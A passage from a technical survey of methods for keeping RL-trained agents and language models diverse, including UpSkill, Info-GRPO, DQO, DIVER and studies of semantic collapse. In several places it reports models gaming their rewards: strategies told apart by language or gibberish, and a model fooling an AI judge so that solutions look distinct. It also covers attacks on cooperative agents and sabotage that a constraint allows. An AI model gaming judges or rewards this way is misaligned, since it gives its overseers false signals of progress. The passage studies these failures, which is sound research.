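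Lauffer and colleagues saw adaptability most clearly when they paired agents from separate training runs. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how strongly training encouraged randomness couldn't work together at all. Agents trained with manipulators could receive onions from almost any partner. They also did better than the alternatives in two more complicated kitchens, and about as well or better in Hanabi.

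The advantage largely disappeared in a version of STORM where agents couldn't see their partner's position and so couldn't adjust to it. Lauffer and colleagues attacked fixed agents with partners that were hard for them to play with but easy for some other agent. The attack cut the reward of ordinary self-play agents from 0.98 to 0.16, and that of agents trained for diversity with manipulators from 0.98 to 0.25. Diversity training therefore added little protection against the attack, whereas agents that had trained against this kind of attack fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

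### Sabotage that the constraint still allows

A best response only has to earn the highest expected reward with one partner, so it can do anything in situations that never arise with that partner. Suppose a cook's imagined partner always starts by moving a plate. The cook works normally after this signal and blocks the dispenser without it. Because the signal always comes, the cook earns the maximum with that partner and its policy is a best response. The formal constraint therefore permits both the handshake and the sabotage. Game theorists exclude similar behaviour with a stronger condition, which requires a strategy to be optimal in every situation that could arise.

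Even a wasteful handshake can satisfy the definition, because the imagined partner doesn't have to be rational. The partner could refuse to cook until the agent wastes ten seconds on a ritual, which would make performing the ritual the best response. In the actual algorithm, practice with the rest of the population probably gives some protection, because agents lose reward if they sabotage outsiders. But that protection comes from the extra training term and has to stay weak enough for the manipulators to work.

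Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that training converges to policies that satisfy the constraint. The derivatives through the agents' learning are noisy and require large batches of games. The method takes about three times as long as cross-play minimisation without manipulators, which takes about twice as long as self-play.

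## A language model trained to give distinct solutions

The game-playing methods train several agents to differ. A single language model can act as all the agents if the prompt includes a number specifying which one. UpSkill, a method from February 2026, uses this approach to counteract the loss of variety that ordinary reinforcement learning causes. It rewards the model for writing text from which the number can be inferred.

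### Why rewarding correct answers narrows a model

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes many different correct solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this reward gives no reason to keep any variety. Training also tends to reduce it. If a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest, both methods earn the same reward, but training strengthens A more because A appears four times as often in the samples. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable score per option, a step of size 1 changes each score by the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A's score rises by 0.20 and B's by 0.05, so the ratio of A to B rises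 from 4 to about 4.65, and the next batch contains even more of A.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

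Researchers disagree about what such a decline means. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the training doesn't produce new reasoning patterns, and that trained models remain bounded by their base models. Chen and colleagues reply that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, because it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that the decline depends on the choice of training problems and isn't inevitable with reinforcement learning.

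In theory, GRPO's usual penalty on divergence from the starting model should help. With an ideal network, the best policy under this penalty raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the ratio of method A to method B stays at four to one. A real network can't represent every distribution, so the best policy it can represent may not preserve these ratios. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and roughly keeps the original balance among the three. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With a weak enough penalty, the second scores higher.

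Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more drastic failure: accuracy climbs and then suddenly collapses. The collapse happened in two families of models, including in runs with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. They attribute it to the model concentrating on a single strategy, and prove that no penalty of fixed weight can prevent this if one strategy earns sufficiently more reward than the next best. Their proof doesn't cover the case of two equally reliable methods, which an ideal network would keep in proportion.

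### UpSkill's reward

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, add a reward for variety. The group includes Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on *Diversity is All You Need*, and UpSkill applies the same idea to text. Each prompt begins with a strategy number $z$, drawn at random from 1 to $N$, followed by the question $x$. The strategy number takes the place of the agent's identity, and the consensus is the average of the $N$ strategies. For an answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the bonus is

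$$r_{\text{TMI}} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\,|\,x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t\,|\,x,z',y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The code multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the reward for a correct answer. At test time, the model answers once under each strategy number.

Suppose there are five strategies, and a particular next token has a probability of 0.6 under strategy 2 and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is 0.2, so the reward for writing that token under strategy 2 is $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ nats. The reward is zero for a token with the same probability under every strategy, and negative for one that is less likely under the current strategy than on average.

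If the second token has the same probabilities, the code adds another 1.10 nats, for a total of 2.20. This exceeds the limit of $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats for five strategies because UpSkill's code, like Li and colleagues' football code, weights the strategies equally at every step, although the first token has already made strategy 2 more likely. The whole text has a probability of 0.36 under strategy 2 and 0.01 under each of the others, an average of 0.08, so calculating the bonus for the whole text at once gives $\log(0.36/0.08) = 1.50$ nats. In UpSkill's training logs, the average bonus reaches 8.05 in two runs, five times the limit, and is negative in other runs, which mutual information can't be. The bonus rewards distinguishable strategies, but its size isn't a reliable measure of how much information the answers carry.

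UpSkill can also subtract a KL penalty, which Shah and colleagues apply to the average of the strategies rather than to each one. This should reduce the conflict between the usual penalty and an identity reward, because the strategies can differ from one another as long as their average stays close to the starting model.

### The arithmetic test

The first experiment used a very small network that saw three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Given 2, 3 and 6, for example, it could write 2 × 3. After a short period of supervised training, pass@1 was 0.313 and pass@5 was 0.665. Shah and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning with and without the bonus, using five strategies:

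| Reward | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Correctness and bonus | 0.390 | 0.897 |

Without the bonus, the network gave practically the same answer every time, so four extra attempts added nothing. With it, the strategies specialised in different operations, and one used only division and remainders. Five independent attempts that each succeed 39% of the time would solve at most 91.6% of problems on average, so the five strategies did about as well as independent attempts could. However, the bonus also halved the model's single-attempt accuracy. It conflicts directly with correctness in this task because changing any of the three output symbols usually changes the result.

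An ablation weakens the case for the bonus. Shah and colleagues started from the same network and replaced the bonus with a modest KL penalty. Across four settings, pass@5 ended between 0.927 and 0.944 and pass@1 between 0.908 and 0.917. The penalty did better than the bonus on both measures, and adding the bonus to it lowered pass@5 at every weight they tried. The bonus helped only when they started from a weaker network, where choosing the best weight added about three points on average. For the stronger network, the problem seems to have been that training without a penalty settled on one answer too early.

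### Grade-school mathematics

The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. Shah and colleagues trained three models with five strategies and no KL penalty. Two were general models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The third was a smaller mathematics model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The results, as pass@1 followed by pass@5, were:

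| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.4%, 86.0% | 58.5%, 89.8% | 64.7%, 93.0% |
| Llama | 77.0%, 90.4% | 84.2%, 93.2% | 78.0%, 94.0% |
| R1-distilled | 31.2%, 70.4% | 36.2%, 75.6% | 20.4%, 60.6% |

Only Qwen clearly benefited from the bonus, which increased its gain in pass@5 from 3.8 to 7.0 points. Llama's gain rose from 2.8 to 3.6 points, but that difference amounts to four problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. Llama's pass@1 was also 6.2 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. For the R1-distilled model, the bonus turned a 5.2-point gain in pass@5 into a 9.8-point loss.

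These figures also come from selected runs. Shah and colleagues trained each model under four settings with the bonus and three without. They evaluated a run only if its correctness improved during training and, where it used the bonus, the bonus rose above zero. Three of Qwen's four bonus runs qualified, but only one of Llama's and one of the R1-distilled model's did. Some baseline runs also failed to qualify, and the table shows the run with the highest pass@5 in each case. Selecting runs this way is reasonable for finding out whether the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it will. In the training logs, the bonus for the one evaluated Llama run averaged −0.57 over the last 100 steps, so it is doubtful that the bonus was still separating that model's strategies.

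Qwen also improved when trained on the bonus alone. Its pass@5 rose by 5.2 points, more than with the correctness reward alone, and its pass@1 rose by 8.2 points, though Shah and colleagues had to use a checkpoint from before the run collapsed. The bonus doesn't use correct answers, so it has no obvious way to teach arithmetic. Some of the gain may come from something other than variety, such as answers in a format that the scoring code parses more reliably.

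The benefit didn't carry over to programming. On HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, Qwen trained on GSM8K reached the same best pass@5 with and without the bonus, 82.9%. Llama's score fell from 72.6% before training to 68.3% after training with the bonus. On GSM8K, using ten or twenty strategies instead of five didn't raise pass@5. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra strategies don't help because many of the problems have only one or two broad solutions.

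### What the strategies learned

One Qwen model used Spanish for one strategy, Chinese for another and programming syntax for a third. These strategies are easy to tell apart, so the model can earn the bonus without finding a different solution. A Llama model's strategies included a clean step-by-step style, one that began by repeating the problem, a very long-winded one and a chaotic one. The chaotic strategy got only 54.6% of answers right, while the others got between 72.2% and 79.2%.

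Shah and colleagues show two answers to a laundry problem, each produced by a different strategy. Both answers divide 400 by 4, divide 400 by 2, and subtract. One also lists the given facts and writes an equation before the first division. The difference is mostly surface diversity, meaning a difference in presentation rather than approach. The arithmetic test is the clearest case of different approaches, because its outputs are too short to differ in presentation.

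The bonus could also push the strategies into separate kinds of "gibberish", which are perfectly distinguishable but almost never correct. This was a common cause of failed runs, and the model had difficulty recovering from it. The R1-distilled model often repeated a word or phrase endlessly.

Shah and colleagues also tried rewarding differences in meaning. They turned each answer into an embedding and used KSG, the nearest-neighbour estimator, to measure the mutual information between embeddings and strategy numbers. Each estimate used only 30 answers per question, six from each of five strategies, and gave one number for the whole set, so it didn't show which answers should be rewarded. Training often became unstable, and some of Qwen's strategies became incoherent or repetitive. The R1-distilled model improved only occasionally. An earlier version of the work, *Structured Response Diversity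 with Mutual Information* by Shah, Yang and colleagues, presented this as one of two complementary rewards. By February 2026 they had moved it to the ablations.

### The theorem about pass@k

Shah and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, mutual information guarantees an improvement in pass@k. The first assumption is that the strategies average out to the base model, the model before training. If the base model solves a problem 50% of the time, two attempts solve it with a probability of 75%. If the model is instead split into two strategies that succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but trying each once solves the problem with a probability of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 91\%$. For a fixed average, making the success rates unequal always raises pass@k.

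To connect this to mutual information, they need a second assumption. Let $a_z$ be the success rate of strategy $z$ and $a$ that of the base model. Then

$$|a_z - a| \geq \eta\,\delta(\pi_z, \pi_B)$$

for some $\eta > 0$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the strategy's answers and the base model's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of answers. The assumption therefore says that a strategy that writes different text must also succeed at a different rate. If $I$ is the mutual information between strategy and answer, the theorem states

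$$1 - e^{-k\eta^2 I^2/2\varphi(k)^2} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{pass@}k_M - \text{pass@}k_B}{1 - \text{pass@}k_B} \;\leq\; 1 - e^{-kI/4(1-u)^2}$$

where $M$ is the set of strategies, $B$ is the base model, $u$ is the highest success rate of any strategy, and $\varphi(k) = k\log k/(k-1)$. The middle expression is the fraction of the base model's failures that the strategies remove. With five strategies, $I = 1$ nat and $\eta = 0.5$, the guarantee is about 14%. With $\eta = 0.1$ it is only 0.6%. The upper bound shows that some mutual information is necessary, but if the best strategy is right 90% of the time, even 0.01 nats would allow the strategies to remove 71% of failures.

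The first assumption, that the strategies average out to the base model, can't hold in the main experiments. If it did, pass@1 would stay the same, but Qwen's rose by 11.3 points and the R1-distilled model's fell by 10.8. The runs that combined the bonus with a strong KL penalty and no correctness reward are a better test. In all three, pass@1 stayed within 1.6 points of the base model's, and pass@5 rose by 4.0 points for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 0.8 for the R1-distilled model. These modest gains are in the predicted direction and are the best evidence for the theorem.

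The second assumption excludes the kind of gaming that the bonus permits. If the strategies differ only in how many full stops they add, their success rates are equal, so $\eta$ would have to be zero and the guarantee disappears. Shah and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that strategies differ in meaning as well as style, but the bonus doesn't ensure this. In the Qwen runs, a larger bonus also didn't always come with a higher pass@5. The run with the highest pass@5, 93.0%, had an average bonus of 0.43, while the two listed at 8.05 reached 91.2% and 91.6%.

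### Info-GRPO

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, use a similar idea to improve a model that will receive ordinary prompts at test time. Their method, Info-GRPO, generates 16 answers to each training question. Eight come from the plain prompt and eight from a prompt that also mentions a "random seed" between 1 and 10. The number has no meaning at first, like UpSkill's strategy number. The added objective is

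$$\lambda\big(\alpha H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\big)$$

where $H_{\text{plain}}$ is the entropy of the answers to plain prompts, $H_{\text{seeded}}$ is the entropy once the seed is known, $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. It encourages the model to stay somewhat uncertain without a seed and to become confident with one.

This resembles the formula for mutual information, $H(X) - H(X\,|\,Z)$, but in that formula $H(X)$ is the entropy of answers pooled across all seeds. The objective uses the entropy of unseeded answers instead, so it doesn't compare answers between seeds. Suppose the model answers a yes/no question at random without a seed, but always answers yes with any seed. The unseeded entropy is 1 bit and the seeded entropy is 0, so the objective is as high as it can be. But which seed the model gets has no influence on its answer, so the mutual information between seed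 and answer is zero.

The seeds seemed to matter, since Hu and colleagues found that embeddings of answers differed more between seeds than between answers from the same seed. But they acknowledge that they didn't run the matched control, which would use the same seed in every seeded prompt. Without it, the improvement could come from the entropy terms alone.

Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was higher than plain GRPO's by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.9 to 4.0 points on three other models. Average pass@8 also rose for all four. Adding seeds without the entropy terms lowered one model's average from 45.0% to 42.2%, compared with 49.1% for the full method. Hu and colleagues trained each version only once, so an unknown part of these differences is due to chance.

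The setting closest to true mutual information, $\alpha = 1$, scored 52.5% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 57.9% for plain GRPO and 62.1% for the usual setting. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, almost all of them extremely improbable at any given point. Raising entropy shifts probability towards these tokens, and one bad token can ruin the rest of a long solution. In a separate test, an ordinary entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary lowered accuracy to 53.2%, while one limited to the more likely tokens left it at 58.1%.

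Higher diversity didn't always improve accuracy. On AIME25, another set of 30 problems, Info-GRPO gave Qwen2.5-7B the most varied answers of the six methods compared, with an average embedding distance of 0.287 against 0.206 for GRPO. Its accuracy was 8.75%, against 10.83% for GRPO. The difference is less than one problem, but Hu and colleagues reasonably suggest that variety only helps if the model can already produce some valid solutions.

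They also tried replacing the numbers with descriptions of approaches. Diversity rose slightly, and accuracy on AIME24 fell from 25.0% to 23.3%, equivalent to half a problem. Huang and colleagues had much better results with named methods. Before training, another language model writes several possible methods for each question, and the model being trained attempts the question with each. A further term keeps any one method from pulling ahead of the rest. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 13.4 points over other training methods. Unlike a bare number, a method's name gives the model a basis for varying its approach, although the model may still ignore it. At test time, the model has to propose a method itself.

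## Rewards for text that differs, in mathematics and open conversation

The experiments in this section reward distance between texts, a common substitute for information measures. Distance is convenient because the training code can compute it for any batch of texts, without numbered strategies, a classifier or the model's own probabilities. The mathematical experiments reward an answer's distance from other answers to the same question, while the conversation experiments reward distance from what the models have recently said.

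### Surface and approach diversity

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such rewards make a model solve mathematics problems in more ways. It distinguishes surface diversity (variation in wording, notation or layout) from approach diversity (variation in the strategies behind correct solutions). Two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools (algebra versus geometry), problem setup (an auxiliary function versus direct substitution) or viewpoint (coordinates versus classical geometry).

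One of their examples has six solutions for the length of a triangle's angle bisector. All six first calculate that the bisector divides the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a standard formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Much of the text is therefore the same whichever approach a solution takes.

For a human reference, Lee and colleagues had 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees compare 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Each pair received two independent labels, "same approach" or "different approach", which matched for 64 pairs (80%). Lee and colleagues decided the other 16 themselves. They had chosen about equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so random labels would have matched about half the time. People found the distinction harder to apply in geometry and in counting and probability,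 where agreement was only 67%, than in intermediate algebra, where it was 91%.

Two common measures often contradicted these labels. One counts the two-word sequences that two solutions share, and the other is the cosine distance between their embeddings. Lee and colleagues tested both by rewriting solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. Even these small changes made solutions with the same approach score as farther apart than unaltered solutions with different approaches. Also changing the whole presentation, such as from compact to wordy, made little further difference. A model rewarded on either measure can therefore get more reward by rephrasing a solution than by finding a new one.

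### An AI judge that counts approaches

For larger experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into groups by approach. Its judgements matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It was reliable where the annotators had agreed, matching 62 of 64 pairs, but not where they had disagreed, matching only 6 of 16, fewer than the 8 expected by chance.

They used the judge to test five diversity measures on sets of four solutions. The measures could usually tell a set with two approaches from a set with one, but did much worse when both sets contained several approaches and one set had an extra approach.

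Many problems don't allow this kind of variety. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. About 33% of the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, passed this filter, as did 49% of the harder OlympiadBench. In GSM8K, on which Shah and colleagues trained UpSkill, only 9 of 1,319 problems passed. The filter also removes problems with short solutions, which exaggerates the difference between GSM8K and the other two collections. Still, the low count fits Shah and colleagues' explanation of why extra strategies didn't help UpSkill on GSM8K.

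### DQO and DIVER

Lee and colleagues then trained models with two existing methods that reward distance. DQO, which *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) introduced, treats the embeddings of a group of answers as arrows and rewards the volume they span. The code enters the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix $M$ and adds the following term to the reward for quality:

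$$\alpha \log\det(M + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\det$ is the determinant, which equals the squared volume, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. If $M$ contains cosine similarities, two answers with a similarity of $s$ have a determinant of $1 - s^2$, which is 0.19 when $s = 0.9$ and 0.75 when $s = 0.5$. Eight answers in two tight clusters span almost no volume, even if the clusters are far apart and the average distance between answers is large. DQO therefore rewards every answer for differing from all the others.

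It still depends on the embeddings, as *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* acknowledges. The paper also warns that the objective is vulnerable to reward hacking if the quality reward checks only the outcome, as it does in most training on mathematics.

DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), gives each correct answer a bonus for differing from the other answers in its group. The textual version of the bonus is the average of $1 - \text{BLEU}$ over the other answers, where BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. The equation version is the fraction of an answer's equations that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five equations, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

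The DIVER paper claims that its way of adding the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If that holds exactly, a model that always writes the same correct solution is still optimal. The bonus could then help the model explore during training, but a fully trained model wouldn't earn more reward by using several correct approaches instead of one.

### What happened to the number of approaches

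Lee and colleagues measured approach coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. They drew up to 64 correct solutions per problem, had the judge group them, and calculated how many groups a random 16 would include. For a problem with $M$ correct solutions, of which $n_i$ use approach $i$, the coverage is

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \binom{M-n_i}{16}\Big/\binom{M}{16}\right)$$

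If 60 of 64 solutions use one approach and 4 use another, the coverage is 1.69. A value near 1.7 can therefore mean that the model uses its second approach only about 6% of the time.

They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH for 100 steps. Coverage comes from MATH problems with several workable approaches, and pass@1 from OlympiadBench:

| Training | 3B coverage | 3B pass@1 | 7B coverage | 7B pass@1 |
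|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 15.2% | 1.956 | 19.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.786 | 27.8% | 1.761 | 37.1% |
| DQO | 1.853 | 26.5% | 1.508 | 31.9% |
| DIVER, textual | 1.519 | 28.2% | 1.524 | 38.4% |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 29.3% | 1.573 | 39.4% |

Every kind of training reduced coverage. On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards reduced it more than plain GRPO did. Results on the 3B model were mixed, and most of the differences between methods are probably due to chance. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, average coverage was 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for textual DIVER and 1.75 for equation DIVER, with standard deviations of about 0.09 to 0.14. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, every trained 3B model also scored below the starting model, and the methods differed little.

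There is therefore good evidence that these rewards fail to preserve approaches, but weaker evidence that they make the loss worse, because the repeated runs cover only the 3B model. Longer training didn't help either. After 200 steps on the 3B model, DQO had higher coverage than GRPO (1.59 against 1.45) but lower pass@1 (25.9% against 31.4%).

Plain GRPO raised the 7B model's pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 66.5% to 71.7%, even though the model's coverage on the MATH problems fell, so a higher pass@k isn't evidence that a model has more approaches.

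DIVER did maintain the measures it rewards. Its textual diversity rose between steps 25 and 100, and Lee and colleagues found that about 81% of the increase came from greater differences in wording between solutions with the same approach. Equation diversity also rose mainly among solutions with the same approach, as the model learned to use fewer approaches but write each in more ways.

None of this directly tests mutual information. DQO and DIVER compare the answers in a batch regardless of what produced them, so they can reward random variation. UpSkill's bonus instead requires the text produced with each strategy number to be recognisable. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model with that bonus, so we can't tell from their coverage figures how many approaches it would preserve.

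### Whether more approaches help

A separate experiment suggests that using more diverse approaches improves results. Lee and colleagues fixed the number of solutions per problem at 16 and varied how many approaches they covered, using approaches proposed by GPT-5.2. Going from one approach to four raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 45.0% to 57.4% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Pass@16 also rose, from 83.9% to 89.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69.3% to 77.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

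The gain was smaller when GPT-4o-mini had to propose its own approaches, with majority-vote accuracy rising from 67.4% to 69.8%. The model must also be able to carry out the approaches. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches and another to write one approach in three formats. The copy trained on different approaches did 11.7 points better on problems whose alternative approaches the model could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives the model could not carry out, the advantage was 3.5 points, which could be chance.

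### Rewarding a model through an AI judge

If wording is a poor guide to approaches, a judge can count the approaches instead, and the model can be rewarded directly for using more of them. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to run throughout training, so Lee and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge. For each question, the 3B model wrote eight solutions and the Qwen judge grouped the correct ones by approach. Each solution in a group of $n$ earned a diversity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a solution alone in its group earned 1, and eight correct solutions in the same group earned about 0.35 each.

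They also tried $1/n$, which rewards rarity more strongly, and a smoothed version, $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$, which rewards it less. These rewards are closely related to entropy. If eight correct solutions each earned $\log(8/n)$ instead, their average reward would equal the entropy of the judge's labels in that batch.

The reward took the place of DIVER's measures, and the rest of the training stayed the same. GPT-5.2 then measured coverage as a second judge that the model had never trained against:

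| Training of the 3B model | Coverage, Qwen judge | Coverage, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Judge reward, $1/n$ | 1.708 | 1.492 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches after training with any of the three rewards than after plain GRPO. It also counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training and after plain GRPO, but fewer after training on that judge's rewards. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ reward, this reversal happened within the first few steps. By the end, coverage had fallen by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would treat as distinct.

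This is probably right, although part of the change happens without a judge. Plain GRPO reduced the gap between the two counts from 0.27 to 0.08, but all three judge rewards moved it further, to between −0.22 and −0.29. Coverage under these rewards, according to GPT-5.2, is also well below the 1.71 that plain GRPO averaged over three seeds.

The exploitation had only a limited benefit. None of the rewards raised the Qwen judge's count above that of the untrained model, and only the smoothed version ended with a count noticeably higher than GRPO's. The model seems to have slowed the decline in its score while its actual range of approaches shrank faster. Accuracy did not reveal this shrinkage, since pass@1 was between 29.4% and 29.7%, slightly higher than with plain GRPO.

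Lee and colleagues don't identify what misled the Qwen judge. In early trials of the judging prompt, judges often treated solutions with the same idea as different because of notation, formatting or an added verification step. Lee and colleagues then told judges in the prompt to ignore such differences, but a weaker judge may still have responded to them. They tested this kind of training on one small model with one judge, and acknowledge that results may differ for larger models. A better judge might also be harder to exploit.

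The same risk would arise if identity information were computed on method labels from another language model, and the data processing inequality doesn't protect against it. Lee and colleagues didn't test a mutual information version, which would require each strategy number to consistently get its own label. A model would then have to mislead the judge in the same way every time it saw that number, and their experiment can't show whether this is easier or harder than in the version they tested.

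### Conversations between copies of a model

In mathematics, correct answers at least keep the model's text meaningful. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with no topic, task or correct answer. Three copies of a model wrote messages in random order, and a referee model selected which messages went to the other copies. Each copy could see recent messages and passages retrieved from earlier in the conversation. The main experiment ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

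Kong and colleagues use "semantic collapse" for conversations that explore an increasingly narrow range of meaning and remain similar to other, separate conversations. They divided each conversation into ten-round intervals and used four main measures:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words used so far.
- Within-run diversity is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the current interval and the first one.
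- Cross-run diversity is the average cosine distance between separate conversations at the same point.
- The normalised Vendi Score is an effective number of distinct meanings, divided by the number of texts compared. It applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the texts' similarity matrix. For two texts, it is 1 if their embeddings are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical.

Vocabulary grew throughout the conversations, but the meaning stayed close to where it started. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because the distance rose at first and then leveled off. The Vendi Score fell only slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. A statistical model that infers topics from word counts, without embeddings, gives better evidence of narrowing. The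 effective number of topics per interval fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100.

A single copy talking to itself levelled off in the same way, so the cause doesn't have to be agreement between agents. Kong and colleagues think models repeatedly reinforce whatever already dominates the conversation. In one smaller model, they found attention patterns that retrieve and favour earlier continuations, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

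For comparison with people, the researchers took six questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum, gave them to groups of three copies of each of four models, and analyzed 20,000 tokens of discussion from each source. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and the Vendi Scores were 0.562 and 0.249. Each Reddit thread had many more contributors than a model group, but after a statistical adjustment for this, the differences were still 0.126 in distance and 0.225 in Vendi Score.

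The Reddit threads still differ from the models' conversations. Kong and colleagues ordered the Reddit comments by time, so consecutive comments may be separate answers to the original question rather than replies to one another. The result is good evidence that these models discuss a question less broadly than a crowd does, but three people talking for hours might also settle on a few subjects.

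### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually with three conversations of 200 rounds for each model and setting. Twelve of them didn't train the models for diversity:

| Change to the conversation | Effect on diversity of meaning |
|---|---|
| More or less random choice of words | No reliable gain, and large losses at the most random setting in two models |
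| Longer messages | Conversations more alike in three of four models |
| Avoiding words that would echo recent messages | Conversations more alike |
| No long-term memory | Conversations more alike |
| More varied retrieved memories | Conversations more alike in two of four models |
| New prompts, including orders not to repeat | No reliable gain |
| Three different models together | Conversations more alike |
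| Models with fewer safety restrictions | More alike with one model, no clear change with the other |
| Altering a model's internal activity to make it less agreeable | No clear change |
| One, five or ten copies | No reliable gain |
| Two other conversation frameworks | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | Only temporary movement |

Vocabulary size is a poor measure of the range of meaning. When Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and its cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. The messages had become random fragments in mixed languages, and their embeddings were so close together that they scored as repetition.

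The interventions that failed were tested on small samples, so some may still work for some models. With Phi-4, for example, one alternative framework raised within-run diversity by an estimated 0.20, more than the average distance in the main experiment, but the increase wasn't statistically significant with three conversations per setting.

### Reinforcement learning for distance

The remaining intervention trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to move away from what the agents had already said. At each turn, the model wrote six candidate messages, and each received the reward

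$$r = 0.7\log(1 - s_{\text{recent}} + \varepsilon) + 0.3\log(1 - s_{\text{early}} + \varepsilon)$$

where $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the message's similarity to the previous two rounds and to other agents' messages in the current round, $s_{\text{early}}$ is its similarity to the first three rounds, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A message with a similarity of 0.9 on both measures earns −2.30, and one with a similarity of 0.5 earns −0.69. Completely unrelated text earns about zero, which is better than either. As in GRPO, the code compares each reward with the group's average and applies a KL penalty, here with a weight of 0.1. Nothing in the reward requires a message to make sense.

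This intervention raised cross-run diversity by 0.259 compared with the untrained model. It was the only one to raise it significantly, but the increase came from repetitive, often nonsensical text. One conversation kept repeating "next step" in English and Chinese among scraps of computer code. Another mixed code and web text with repeated mathematical phrases. Each run repeated different fragments, so the runs were far apart in the embedding space even though none of them explored ideas.

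Within each run, the model made one large shift and then changed little. Kong and colleagues found that diversity rose by 0.403 when measured from the first ten rounds, but by only 0.094, which was not statistically significant, when measured from rounds 11 to 20. The number of different words also levelled off early, whereas it kept growing in the untrained model's conversations.

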